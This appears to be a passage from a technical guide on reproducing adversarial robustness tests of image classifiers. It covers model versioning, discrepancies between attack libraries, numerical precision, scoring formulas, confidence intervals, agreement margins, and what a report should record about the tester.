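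Suppose a tester attacks 1,000 images over a week and the provider updates the service halfway through. Under attack, the service gets 300 of the first 500 right (60%) and 200 of the last 500 (40%). The tester reports a robust accuracy of 50%, which describes neither version. A second party who repeats the test a month later gets 40% and suspects an error. If the tester recorded the time of every response, both could see when the change happened.

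Some providers offer both a general name that always points to the newest model and a dated name that points to one fixed version. The tester should use the dated name if one exists. If the responses include a version number, the tester should save it with each response, because a single entry at the top of the report would not show a change during the test.

When the provider gives no version, the tester can look for updates by sending the same 200 unaltered images before, during and after the attack. If an update changes the answer on 2% of such images, the chance that at least one of the 200 answers changes is

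1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 98%.

If the update changes only one answer in a thousand, the chance of detecting it by comparing answers is about 18%. Comparing confidences is more sensitive, because a new model usually shifts nearly all of them. Rounding on different servers can also cause very small shifts.

The report should list the fields the service returned, such as labels, confidences and error codes, and state how many labels each response contained. Athalye and colleagues treat the type of output as part of the threat model. If a provider stops returning confidences, a later tester will find the attack much harder to carry out, even if the model is the same.

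The raw responses are worth keeping because a second party can use them to score the test again under another rule, for example by accepting any of the top five labels instead of only the first. They also reveal failed requests. If 3% of requests time out and the program counts an empty answer as a wrong label, the attack looks stronger than it was. Once the provider retires the model, the responses may be the only evidence of how it behaved.

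Storing the service's responses is seldom a problem. A query attack that averages 500 calls on each of 10,000 images produces five million responses, which at 500 bytes each take up 2.5 gigabytes before compression. But saved responses cannot replace the service in a new attack. A query attack chooses each image based on the previous responses, so a different attack would soon send images that the first tester never sent.

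### The same attack in different libraries

Testers usually take an attack from a free software library. The library's programmers may have rewritten it from the original paper, so attack programs that share a name can behave differently.

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) measured these differences in *AttackBench* by comparing 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and from the original developers' code. The targets were nine networks, five trained on CIFAR-10 and four on ImageNet. They used each implementation's default settings with few exceptions, and allowed 2,000 passes through the network per image. Classifying an image counts as one pass, and calculating a gradient counts as another.

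They rated each program by an "optimality" score. For every image, they recorded the smallest change with which the program fooled the network. They then plotted robust accuracy against ε, which gives a curve that falls as the permitted change grows. A strong attack makes the curve fall early, leaving a small area under it. For comparison, they built a best-known curve from the smallest change that any of the programs had found for each image. The score is

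optimality = (ρ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ · ε₀ − A*),

where ρ is the clean accuracy, ε₀ is the bound at which the best-known curve reaches zero, A is the area under the tested program's curve up to ε₀, and A* is the area under the best-known curve.

For example, a network classifies two images correctly, so ρ is 1. The best-known changes that fool it have sizes 2 and 6, so ε₀ is 6. The best-known curve is at 100% up to 2 and at 50% from 2 to 6, which gives an area of 4. A weaker program needs a change of 3 for the first image and never fools the network on the second, so its area is 4.5. The weaker program's optimality is (6 − 4.5)/(6 − 4), or 75%.

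A program that matched the best-known result on every image would score 100%, and one that found nothing within ε₀ would score 0%. Cinà and colleagues average the score over the networks for each dataset. The score measures an attack program against the others in the comparison, so a score of 100% would not rule out a better attack.

The clearest differences involved Auto-PGD, the attack with automatic step sizes that AutoAttack includes. The L1 norm in the first row adds up the changes to all the pixel values:

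| Dataset and norm | Stronger version | Weaker version | Difference in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L1 | Original code, 90.9% | ART, 26% | One random start against five |
| ImageNet, L2 | AdvLib, 95.9% | Original code, 36.2% | DLR loss against cross-entropy |
| ImageNet, L∞ | AdvLib, 97.0% | Original code, 39.1% | DLR loss against cross-entropy |

ART and AdvLib are two of the libraries. AdvLib's version also did well in the CIFAR-10 test. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a short summary of the project, credits the 90.9% to AdvLib instead of the original code. The main paper gives a more detailed account.

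More random starts made the attack worse because they used up the limit of 2,000 passes. Auto-PGD works at one fixed bound, so AttackBench had to run it repeatedly at different bounds to find the smallest change that worked. With five starts at each bound, ART's version reached the limit before it could try the smaller bounds. In an ordinary test with one bound and no limit on passes, five starts should find at least as many harmful changes as one. The 26% therefore reflects how badly ART's default suited this comparison, and a tester who used ART would not necessarily have overestimated robustness by a similar amount. Under the L∞ norm on CIFAR-10, the difference was much smaller, with ART's version scoring 77.5% and the original 97.5%.

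The ImageNet results are more worrying for testers because the loss affects an attack even when it has plenty of time. They also show that the original developers' code is not always the safest choice. If a report names "Auto-PGD" but not the library and version, the second party must guess which of these programs produced the score.

Some versions of the FAB and CW attacks calculate two gradients separately when one combined calculation would be enough. Each step then needs an extra pass, so the attack can take fewer steps before it reaches the limit.

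Cinà and colleagues mention five programming errors in their introduction and describe three in their results:

- The original code for the BB attack crashes unless its starting images all fool the network.
- The DeepFool attack in the TorchAttacks library can fail on a whole batch of images because of one label number.
- The L0 version of the FMN attack in the Foolbox library, which tries to change as few pixel values as possible, can crash while bringing an image back within the limits.

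A crash is easier to notice than a wrong number, but it can still distort a result if the tester skips the batches that crash, because the score then covers fewer images than the report says. Other programs finished their runs but performed badly. Foolbox's version of BB succeeded on only 38% to 43% of CIFAR-10 images, depending on the norm, even with no limit on how much it could change each image.

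### DEEPSEC

When one team rewrites many attacks and defences at once, it can introduce flaws. An earlier example is DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences in a single program, which was presented at a leading security conference in 2019. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models* (Carlini, 2019) examined four of its attacks and one of its defences and found at least one significant flaw in each.

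The attack figures were well below those from other programs on MNIST:

| Attack | Success rate in DEEPSEC | Success rate elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method (FGSM) | 30.4% | 66% in Carlini's version, on DEEPSEC's model |
| JSMA | 76% | 95% with the official code in the CleverHans library |
| BIM | 75.6% | 100% in earlier work |
| PGD | 82.4% | 100% in earlier work |

The FGSM comparison is the most informative, because both programs attacked the same model. For BIM and PGD, some of the difference could come from the models.

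DEEPSEC reimplemented the adversarial training defence of Mądry and colleagues, but its version trained partly on clean images instead of only on attacked ones, used a smaller network, and went through the training data 20 times instead of 83. DEEPSEC then concluded that a weaker form of adversarial training worked better, which contradicted earlier results. Testing a retrained model under the original method's name can therefore lead to wrong conclusions about that method.

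DEEPSEC generated its adversarial images on undefended models and then tested the defended models on them, although its report described the tests as white-box. Carlini objects that these were transfer attacks, which are usually much weaker. A reader could have spotted the problem if the report had identified the model used to compute the gradients.

The comparison of two further attacks, LLC and ILLC, was misleading for a different reason. LLC's 39% success rate covered only the 134 images that had already fooled the undefended model, while ILLC's 16.3% covered all 1,000. LLC therefore succeeded on about 52 images and ILLC on 163, even though LLC's higher rate made it appear stronger.

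Rewriting an attack can expose errors in the old version, and Carlini does not conclude that people should stop doing it. But programmers should compare the new version with the old one on the same model before publishing. Correct, open versions of all five methods already existed, and the DEEPSEC team had not checked its own against them.

### How much a result can vary between runs

DEEPSEC published no error bars. When Carlini ran its FGSM program 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. The results roughly followed a bell curve, so two runs of the program would differ by more than 10 points about 30% of the time.

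This measurement helps separate chance from error. The published 30.4% is well within the normal variation, but the 66% from Carlini's own version is almost five standard deviations above the average, which is too far to be due to chance.

The critique does not explain what varied between the runs, and the textbook version of FGSM is deterministic. Drawing a new random sample of 1,000 images for each run would have produced a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points, so something else in the program must have changed. Without a record of the seed and settings, a second party could not find out what it was.

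One program may need several seeds, because the main programming language, the numerical library and the graphics processor can each have their own random number generator. The batch size, which is the number of images the program handles at once, can change which random numbers each image receives, so the tester should record it along with all the seeds. Fixing the seeds makes a run repeatable, but measuring how much the score depends on chance requires runs with different seeds.

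### Library versions

A change to a library can alter the score even when the model, images and attack stay the same. Until May 2022, the RobustBench software enlarged ImageNet-C images, which were already 224 × 224 pixels, to 256 × 256 and then cropped them to 224 × 224. When Croce and colleagues removed this step, the top two models in the ranking changed places.

The version number may not show which code a tester used. The page still offers version 1.0 as the latest stable version. Ecosyste.ms dates version 1.0 to November 2021, so it should still contain the unnecessary step. The number 1.1.1 belongs to a package from April 2025, but the code repository also has a "v1.1.1-test" from March 2023. A report can identify the code exactly by giving the commit identifier, which a version-control system assigns to one exact state of the code, or, for a downloaded package, a checksum.

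The tester should save the full list of installed libraries, because the attack library depends on others for reading images, resizing them and calculating gradients. Most package managers can produce this list with one command.

### Hardware and numerical precision

Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. A machine that keeps three significant digits calculates (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds away each 0.4 in turn. It calculates 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. Real machines keep many more digits, but a network adds up millions of numbers, and different models of graphics processor divide the work differently. Some calculations can add the same numbers in a different order on each run.

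PGD can magnify these differences because it uses only the sign of each gradient. Suppose one machine calculates a gradient of 0.000000001 for a pixel value and another calculates −0.000000001. With a step size of two brightness levels, the first machine raises the value by two and the second lowers it by two, so the two values differ by four levels after one step. Later steps start from different images.

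The attacked images can differ considerably pixel by pixel while the robust accuracy barely changes, because most images are either easy or very hard to attack. A few borderline images may still change the ranking of models with close scores. The RobustBench list for CIFAR-10 under the L∞ norm contains three pairs of models with identical scores, and a changed result on one of the 10,000 images would break any of these ties.

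Numerical precision can have a larger effect. Programs usually store numbers in 32 bits, but many use 16 to save time and memory. The smallest positive number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in the standard 16-bit format and about 10⁻⁴⁵ in 32 bits. If a program calculates probabilities in 16 bits, a wrong label's probability becomes zero once the correct label leads by about 17 logits, compared with about 100 in 32 bits. If the lead is 30, an attack that uses cross-entropy loss could therefore work normally in 32 bits but get a zero gradient in 16, which would make the model appear more robust.

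The defence itself can also cause numerical problems. Athalye and colleagues found that stochastic activation pruning divided by numbers very close to zero, which made the gradients explode. They had to fix this before their attack could reduce the accuracy to 0%. A tester should record the numerical precision of both the model and the attack, and count any gradients that are zero, infinite or undefined.

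### What a container can fix

A container is a package that holds a program together with its libraries and most of the system files it needs. A second party who runs the tester's container gets the same library versions without installing each one. That solves many problems, but not all:

| Possible difference | Does a container fix it? |
|---|---|
| Library versions and default settings | Yes |
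| Seeds and batch size | Only if the program inside sets them |
| Numerical precision | Mostly, though some processors use shorter numbers for certain calculations |
| Processor type and graphics driver | No, because they belong to the host computer |
| Files that the program downloads when it starts | No, unless the tester stores them in the container |
| A model behind an API | No |
| Errors in the attack code | No, because the container preserves them |

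The report should identify the container by its checksum, since a label such as "latest" can later refer to a different container. The tester should also publish the source code and a list of the libraries in the container, because those libraries may not work with a graphics processor bought in five years.

A second party who gets a different score on another machine needs to find where the two runs diverged. The tester can make this much easier by also releasing the logits, the first-step gradient and the final attacked image for the ten or so images whose processed pixel values they release. If the pixel values match but the logits differ by several per cent, the second party probably has the wrong checkpoint or model code. If the logits and first-step gradients agree to five digits but the attacked images do not, the likely causes are rounding, random starts or a difference in the attack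 program. The second party can check for a difference in the attack program by running both programs on one machine with the same starting images.

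## How results are scored and when two results agree

Two parties can get the same answer from a classifier on every image and still publish different scores, because there are several ways to turn the answers into a percentage. When their scores differ, they also need a way to tell a real disagreement from chance.

### Average and worst-case scores

Clauses 4.7.1 to 4.7.5 of the IEEE standard recommend formulas for the scores. The tester gives each answer a result of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For M clean images,

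accuracy = (sum of the M results) / M.

For the attacks, let r(i, j) be the result for image i under attack j, and let K be the number of attacks. Then

robustness to attack j = [r(1, j) + r(2, j) + … + r(M, j)] / M,

average robustness = (sum of the K robustness scores) / K,

worst-case robustness = (sum over all images of r(i, 1) × r(i, 2) × … × r(i, K)) / M.

The product in the last formula is 1 only if the service is right about the image under every attack. The formulas for corruptions have the same form.

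Suppose a service classifies four clean images correctly, and the tester then runs three attacks on each:

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% |

If three attacks are each run on the same four images and each succeeds on a different image, the average robustness is 75%. The worst-case robustness is only 25%, because an attacker who can try all three attacks succeeds on three of the four images. A reader can't work out the worst case from the three separate scores, because each score would also be 75% if all the attacks succeeded on the same image, and the worst-case robustness would then be 75%.

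AutoAttack uses the worst case, counting an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein also published the score for each attack, so it is possible to calculate the average that the IEEE formula would give. The table shows three of the CIFAR-10 models they tested, developed by Carmon, Xiao and Pang with their colleagues:

| Developers | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | Average | Worst case |
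|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 62.0% | 59.53% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 43.0% | 18.50% |
| Pang and colleagues | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 31.3% | 0.00% |

FAB found no harmful changes on the Xiao model, so its score of 79.28% is the model's clean accuracy. Without FAB, the average would be 30.9% instead of 43.0%. A provider could therefore raise its average score by asking the tester to add attacks that don't work, whereas adding an attack can never raise the worst-case score.

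Carlini criticised DEEPSEC for ranking defences by their average performance across attacks. A DEEPSEC score of 60% means that an attacker who picks a norm at random, and then a random attack for that norm, fails 60% of the time, but no real attacker would choose attacks this way.

For corruptions, the average is more reasonable, since fog and blur are not targeted at the images they harm most. But testers still have to state how the severities enter the formulas. With 15 corruptions at five severities, the average is the same whether testers treat the results as 75 corruptions or first average each corruption over its severities. But the worst case over all 75 versions will usually be much lower than the worst case over the 15 corruptions at one moderate severity.

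The standard's score names are too inconsistent to replace the formulas. The list that opens clause 4.7 describes "Robustness_Corr" as an average, but clause 4.7.2 uses that name for a single corruption and calls the average "Average_Robustness_Corr". Clause 5.4, which covers attacks, uses the corruption names for the average and worst-case scores. It also refers to clause 4.7.6 instead of clause 4.7.5, which has the worst-case formula for attacks. The formula in clause 4.7.5 multiplies the results from 1 to N, although N is the number of corruptions and K the number of attacks. With 16 corruptions and 28 attacks, a program that followed it literally would ignore 12 of the attacks. A report should print each formula next to its score and list the attacks it covers.

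### What the attack success rate counts

Clause 5.4 requires an attack success rate for query attacks but does not define its denominator. One of the models that Croce and Hein tested, by Alayrac and colleagues, shows how much this matters. It classified 8,646 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly before the attack and 5,603 afterwards, a robust accuracy of 56.03%. The attack therefore changed 3,043 correct answers into wrong ones. The same run supports three success rates:

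| What counts as a success | Denominator | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A correct answer that became wrong | All 10,000 images | 30.4% |
| A correct answer that became wrong | The 8,646 images first classified correctly | 35.2% |
| Any wrong answer after the attack | All 10,000 images | 44.0% |

Cinà and colleagues count any misclassified image within the bound and divide by the total number of images, as in the last row. Their printed formula applies the classifier to the original image, but the surrounding text makes clear that they mean the altered one.

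A reader who knows the definition can convert between the scores. For the second row,

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate),

or 86.46% × (1 − 0.352) ≈ 56.0%. Without the definition, a second party might get 44% where the original report has 35% and look for an error that does not exist.

The average number of queries has the same problem. The standard requires this average but does not specify which images it covers. Suppose an attack succeeds on six images after 200 queries each and fails on four after using its full budget of 1,000 queries on each. The average is 200 if the tester counts only the successes and 520 if the tester counts every image.

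### When an answer counts as correct

If a service gives one label per image, its answer is correct when it matches the image's label. Clause 4.7.6 has more complicated rules for services that return several labels with confidences. For example, the photograph mentioned earlier is labelled "ball games" in one label set and "baseball" in the other. For the first set, the service returns "ball games" with 60% confidence and "running" with 40%. For the second, it returns "baseball" with 70%.

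The tester and requester have to agree on two rules. One decides whether the service is right for each label set, and the other decides how many sets it must get right:

| Rule for each label set | First set | Second set | Image, if both must be right | Image, if one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top answer matches | Right | Right | Correct | Correct |
| Either of the top two matches | Right | Right | Correct | Correct |
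| An answer above 65% matches | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Correct |

Under the 65% rule, the service has no accepted answer for the first set, so the image fails if both labels must be right. The service's output is the same in every row.

A threshold makes the score depend on confidence as well as the answer. If fog lowers the confidence in "baseball" from 70% to 60%, the tester records an error even though the service still ranks "baseball" first. A provider could also change its score by rescaling its confidences, without changing any answers. In the standard's version of this example, the service also gives "golfball" 40%, so the confidences for the second set add up to 110%. These confidences are evidently not shares of a whole, and 65% from one service may not be comparable with 65% from another.

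The attack should use the same correctness rule as the scoring. Under clause 5.4, a query attack ends as soon as the service misclassifies the image. If the attack program stops when the top answer changes, but the scoring accepts either of the top two, many of the attacks it records as successful will be scored as correct answers. The attack might have pushed the correct label out of the top two if it had continued.

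For object detection, the standard replaces confidence with intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 100 pixels square and one is 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. The detection passes a threshold of 0.5 but fails one of 0.75.

### Sampling error

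A tester usually wants to know how a model performs on images in general, not only on those in the test. If the test images are a random sample of n images and the model gets a share p of them right, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The square root is the standard error. If the tester drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. For two tests on separate samples, the standard error of the difference is larger by a factor of √2 when both have the same size and similar scores. At a robust accuracy of 56%, this gives:

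| Images in each test | 95% interval for one test | Difference that chance exceeds only 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.7 points | 13.8 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | 4.4 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | 1.4 points |

Clause 5.1 recommends 10,000 images "to gain statistical significance". That many images keeps the confidence interval within about one point either way, but whether a difference between two results is significant also depends on its size. The interval also doesn't account for a weak attack, which inflated the original score of Ensemble Everything Everywhere by far more than sampling error could.

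Instead of using the formula, a tester can use the bootstrap. A program draws images at random from the test results, putting each one back, until it has a set of the original size. It calculates the score, repeats the process many times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) used 2,000 repetitions in its test of a detector of AI-generated images. The detector's accuracy was 99.2% on clean images (interval 98.3% to 100%) and 82.0% under attack (interval 78.3% to 85.8%). Intervals of this width suggest a sample of about 400 images.

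Both methods need care when a test includes several versions of one photograph. If a tester applies 15 corruptions to 1,000 photographs and treats the 15,000 results as independent, the interval at 56% is only ±0.8 points. But a photograph that is hard to recognise in fog is often hard to recognise when blurred, so the true interval is between ±0.8 and ±3.1 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles the same problem, for questions asked in several wordings, by resampling whole questions with all their wordings instead of individual wordings. An image tester can likewise resample whole photographs with all their versions. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing test results, cites a finding that accounting for repeated sampling of the same item can more than triple standard errors.

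### Comparing results image by image

The 4.4-point figure applies to two tests on different images. Most repeats use the same images, so an unusually easy or hard sample affects both scores alike. The second party can then make a paired comparison based on the images whose result changed.

Let b be the number of images that the model got right only in the original test, and c the number it got right only in the repeat. With n images, the difference between the scores is (b − c)/n, and its 95% interval is approximately

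(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Suppose the model gets 560 of 1,000 images right in the original test and 540 in the repeat. Two quite different sets of results could lie behind those totals:

| Right only in the original | Right only in the repeat | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 2.0 points | 0.9 to 3.1 points |
| 220 | 200 | 2.0 points | −2.0 to 6.0 points |

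In the first case, 25 of the 30 changes go in the same direction. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 3,000 tries. The attack in the repeat was probably stronger, perhaps because it took more steps. In an unpaired comparison, the two-point difference would not have been statistically significant.

In the second case, chance could explain the difference between the totals, but the result changed on 420 of the 1,000 images. Two unrelated models with these scores would differ on about 490, so the second party should suspect a wrong checkpoint or a mix-up in the order of the images.

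*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that paired comparisons, when averaged over repeated answers, can detect differences several times smaller than unpaired comparisons can. That work concerns language models, but the same statistics apply to images. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that developers who compare several models publish the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlations between the models' scores.

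### Variation between seeds

A larger sample reduces the error from the choice of images, but not necessarily the variation from a program's random choices. Croce and Hein measured this variation for defences that make random choices, running each test five times on the same images. These are two of their results, with the standard error from the formula added:

| Defence | Images | Mean robust accuracy | Standard deviation between runs | Standard error for one run |
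|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEM-10 | 10,000 | 9.92% | 0.03 points | 0.30 points |
| Yang and colleagues, with adversarial training | 1,000 | 26.3% | 0.85 points | 1.39 points |

If a report gave JEM-10's score as "9.92% ± 0.03", a reader could wrongly expect almost the same score on new images. The uncertainty from the choice of images is about ten times larger than 0.03.

The two errors overlap. If the random choices for each image are independent, the formula for a single run already includes their effect. For the defence by Yang and colleagues, the part of the standard error due to the images is then √(1.39² − 0.85²), or about 1.1 points. Averaging over many runs would reduce the standard error from 1.4 to about 1.1 points, and reducing it further would require more images.

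A random choice that affects many images at once can cause much more variation than the formula predicts. This may be why DEEPSEC's results varied so much between runs. A report should include the number of images, the number of runs, and the kind of variation its error bars measure.

The first party can also compare two of its own runs image by image. This is a null test, a comparison with no real difference to find. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes one for its language models. If the results for 30 of 1,000 images change between the first party's own runs, about equally in both directions, a second party who sees 30 similar changes has no reason to suspect a fault. If the second party sees 200, the seed probably doesn't explain them.

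### The 10% rule

Some reproducibility studies use a simpler criterion. *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025) counted an experiment as reproducible if the repeated result was within 10% of the claimed value, a rule taken from *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019).

Raff used a fixed margin only "as a last resort". He first checked whether his own code confirmed at least 75% of a paper's claims. For comparisons between algorithms, he required at least 90% agreement with the published rankings. For improvements measured in orders of magnitude, he accepted any result of the same order, such as a 300-fold speed-up where the paper claimed 700-fold. These criteria suited his study because its 255 papers covered topics too varied for a single margin in points.

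The 10% rule is a poor test of agreement for robustness scores because Olszewski and colleagues do not say whether they mean 10% of the value or 10 percentage points. If the claimed score is 56%, a repeated test agrees with it at anything from 50.4% to 61.6% under the first reading, and at anything from 46% to 66% under the second.

Even the narrower range is too wide for large tests. It allows a difference of 5.6 points, four times the 1.4 points that chance would explain between two independent tests with 10,000 images each. Four other CIFAR-10 models in Croce and Hein's comparison, tested at the same ε, have robust accuracies within 10% of the Alayrac model's 56.03%. A second party who loaded any of them by mistake would conclude that they had reproduced the result.

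With 1,000 images in each test, 5.6 points is fairly close to the 4.4 points expected from chance. With 100 images, the rule is too strict, because chance alone can produce a difference of nearly 14 points. It is also too strict for low scores. If the true robust accuracy is 5%, the rule allows a difference of only half a point, and more than half of pairs of independent 1,000-image tests would differ by more than that.

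Agreement can also depend on whether the report states accuracy or error rate, the share of images the model gets wrong. Suppose the report claims 56% robust accuracy and the repeat gives 51%, which is within the permitted 10% of the claimed value. As error rates, the same results are 44% and 49%, and 49% is outside the permitted range of 39.6% to 48.4%.

Raff also accepted results that were better than the published ones. For a defence, that would include a higher robust accuracy, even if it was higher only because the second party used a weaker attack.

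### Setting a margin in advance

A difference that is not statistically significant does not show that two results agree. If two tests on separate samples of 100 images give 56% and 48%, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −6 to 22 points, which includes both no difference and a very large one.

An equivalence test avoids this mistake. The parties first choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant, and they conclude that the results agree only if the whole interval for the difference lies within that margin. Suppose they choose a margin of one percentage point and test the same 10,000 images. If 60 images are classified correctly only in the original test and 40 only in the repeat, the difference is 0.2 points, with an interval from 0.0 to 0.4, so the results agree. If the interval lies partly outside the margin, the parties need more images or runs before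 they can decide.

The margin within which two scores count as agreeing depends on how people will use them. Half a point may matter on a leaderboard, but a hospital that requires at least 50% robust accuracy could tolerate a difference of three points from a score of 56%, since both scores would meet the requirement. The parties should write the margin into the plan, because anyone who sets it after seeing both results can pick one that gives the answer they want.

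The type of repeat determines what they should compare:

| Repeat | What to compare | What would count as agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Re-run with the same seeds and hardware | The result for each image | No changes, or a few that rounding explains |
| Re-run with new seeds | The number and direction of changes | About as many as between two original runs |
| Re-implementation on the same images | The paired difference | The whole interval within the agreed margin |
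| Any repeat on new images | Both scores, and clean accuracy | The whole unpaired interval within the margin, once the parties have ruled out a difference in image difficulty |
| Re-evaluation with a stronger attack | The altered images and the bound | Not expected, since a lower score can be correct |

### Releasing the result for each image

A second party can make most of these comparisons only if the first party releases its results for each image. *evalci* treats an evaluation as "a table of items, not a pair of scalars". For a robustness test, each row of the table should contain:

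- the image's position in the published list and its correct label
- the model's answer and confidence before any change
- its answer and confidence under each attack or corruption
- the size of each change and the number of queries
- the seed or run number, if there was more than one run

From this table, a second party can calculate the average or worst-case score, use any denominator, and draw up a paired comparison.

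A table of ones and zeros for 10,000 images and 28 attacks takes up less than 300 kilobytes at one byte per entry, and full answers with confidences usually need a few tens of megabytes. The table contains no pictures, so a tester can often release it when privacy or copyright prevents the release of the altered images. In that case, the tester can replace the file names with row numbers, as long as they keep the list that links the two.

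## Who did the testing, and why the report must say so

A table of results for each image can show that an attack failed on 560 of 1,000 images, but not how hard the tester tried or how much they knew about designing attacks. A reader needs to know both to judge how strongly those failures support a claim of robustness. IEEE 3129 makes "tester information" one of its seven report items, but neither its definitions nor clause 4.6 explains what the term covers.

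### Self-evaluation and third-party evaluation

Clause 4.4 of the IEEE standard distinguishes self-evaluation, in which the provider tests its own service, from third-party evaluation, in which an outside laboratory tests it, generally at the provider's request and with its permission. Clause 4.5 also allows customers with the necessary expertise to act as testers, although they fit neither category.

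A third-party tester is not necessarily independent. A laboratory that works at the provider's request probably depends on the provider for payment and the next contract. Clause 4.5 mentions a "qualified and independent" tester, but the standard defines neither word.

The usual complaint about self-evaluation is that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", as Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, put it in a keynote described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. AI companies partly accept this criticism. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association, writes that outside assessments can help confirm safety claims, make methods more independent and add expertise. Independence and expertise don't always go together, since a laboratory with no ties to the provider may know much less about attacks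 than the provider's own staff.

### Thirteen defences tested twice

The best evidence that the tester matters comes from Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They chose thirteen defences from papers at three leading conferences, all of which claimed to resist attackers with full knowledge of the model. The defences' own developers had tested them, mostly with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues designed new attacks for each defence, kept to the threat model in its paper, and overcame all thirteen. These are five of the results, all on CIFAR-10:

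| Defence | Main change in the new attack | Accuracy in the original test | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | Gradients estimated from 20,000 slightly altered copies of the image | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble diversity | Larger steps, more steps, repeats and one newer attack | 48% | 0% |
| Error-correcting codes | Unstable calculations removed; each wrong label targeted in turn | 57% | 5% |
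| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Only the relevant detector attacked, instead of all of them | 30% | 11% |
| Mixup inference | Gradients averaged over the defence's random choices | 57% | 43.9% |

In the ensemble-diversity case, most of the drop in accuracy came from putting more effort into the attack. The developers had run several similar attacks for only ten small steps each. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%, using 250 steps reduced it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times reduced it to 7%. Only the final drop, from 7% to zero, required an attack that did not exist when the developers published their defence.

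Other cases needed more skill. One defence for speech recognition transcribes the first part of a recording separately and checks that the result matches the start of the full transcript. Its developers had tried three kinds of adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues suspected a mistake because the attacks sometimes failed even with no limit on the change to the recording. They found that the attack had to push the partial transcript towards the start of the attacker's target sentence, which can differ from the start of the current full transcript. After this and some smaller corrections, the attack always succeeded, with changes only slightly larger than those needed to fool an undefended system.

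Tramèr and colleagues used well-known tools, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the developers' own. They concluded that the problem was the developers' method. The developers had often reused an attack that had worked on an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

The study does not show that the developers were dishonest. All of them had published their code or supplied it on request. Twelve of the thirteen teams confirmed that the new results were accurate, and the remaining team did not respond to the first message. A developer might stop testing too early because they want the defence to work, lack experience with attacks or have a deadline, and the results would look the same in each case.

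The study also doesn't show that outsiders are generally better testers. These outsiders included some of the most experienced attackers in the field, and an ordinary laboratory might have done no better than the developers. They also had an incentive to succeed, because a paper that breaks thirteen defences is easier to publish than one that fails to. They reported every defence they had selected, so they didn't pick out the successes afterwards. But they had selected the defences to illustrate different ideas, so we can't infer from the result what share of all published defences would fail.

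Outside teams can also get different results from one another. Pintor and colleagues later attacked k-winners-take-all with 2,000 altered copies per image instead of 20,000 and left it with 9% accuracy. The original scores in the two studies also differed, so the models or images may explain part of the gap.

### How much a failed attack tells the reader

A successful attack needs little information about the tester, because anyone with the model can check the altered images. For a failed attack, the tester's skill is part of the evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for this kind of evidence, which also applies to a robustness claim:

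new odds that the claim is false = old odds × (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

Here q₁ is the chance that the testing procedure refutes a false claim, and q₀ is the chance that it appears to refute a true one. If someone checks the altered images properly, q₀ should be zero, because no attack within the limits can refute a true claim.

Suppose a reader initially thinks a robustness claim is as likely to be false as true. If an expert who would refute 90% of false claims attacks the model and fails, the chance that the claim is false drops to about 9%. If a beginner who would refute only 20% of false claims fails, the chance drops only to about 44%. A reader told only that the attack failed can't tell which figure applies.

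Nobody knows these rates exactly for a real tester, but a record of the defences the tester has broken gives a rough idea. Kaur makes the related point that the measured rate of harmful answers from a language model depends on the elicitation procedure as well as on the model.

### What to record about the tester

"Tester information" could usefully cover seven things. The entries in the table describe an invented test:

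| Item | Example of an entry | Use to a second party |
|---|---|---|
| Name and contact | Northfield Laboratory, with an email address | Can ask about a missing setting |
| Competence | Two testers, with a list of four defences they have broken | Helps to judge what a failed attack is worth |
| Ties to the provider | Fixed fee from the provider; no shares or other contracts | Shows who might gain from a high score |
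| Who chose the attacks | The provider chose the corruptions; the tester designed the attacks | Separates an easy plan from poor work |
| Access | Top five labels with confidences; no weights or code | Can request the same access, or more |
| Time and computing | 15 working days of design; 400 hours on one graphics processor | Shows how much effort a stronger test should exceed |
| Control of the report | The provider may correct facts but not block publication | Shows whether the provider could have removed a bad result |

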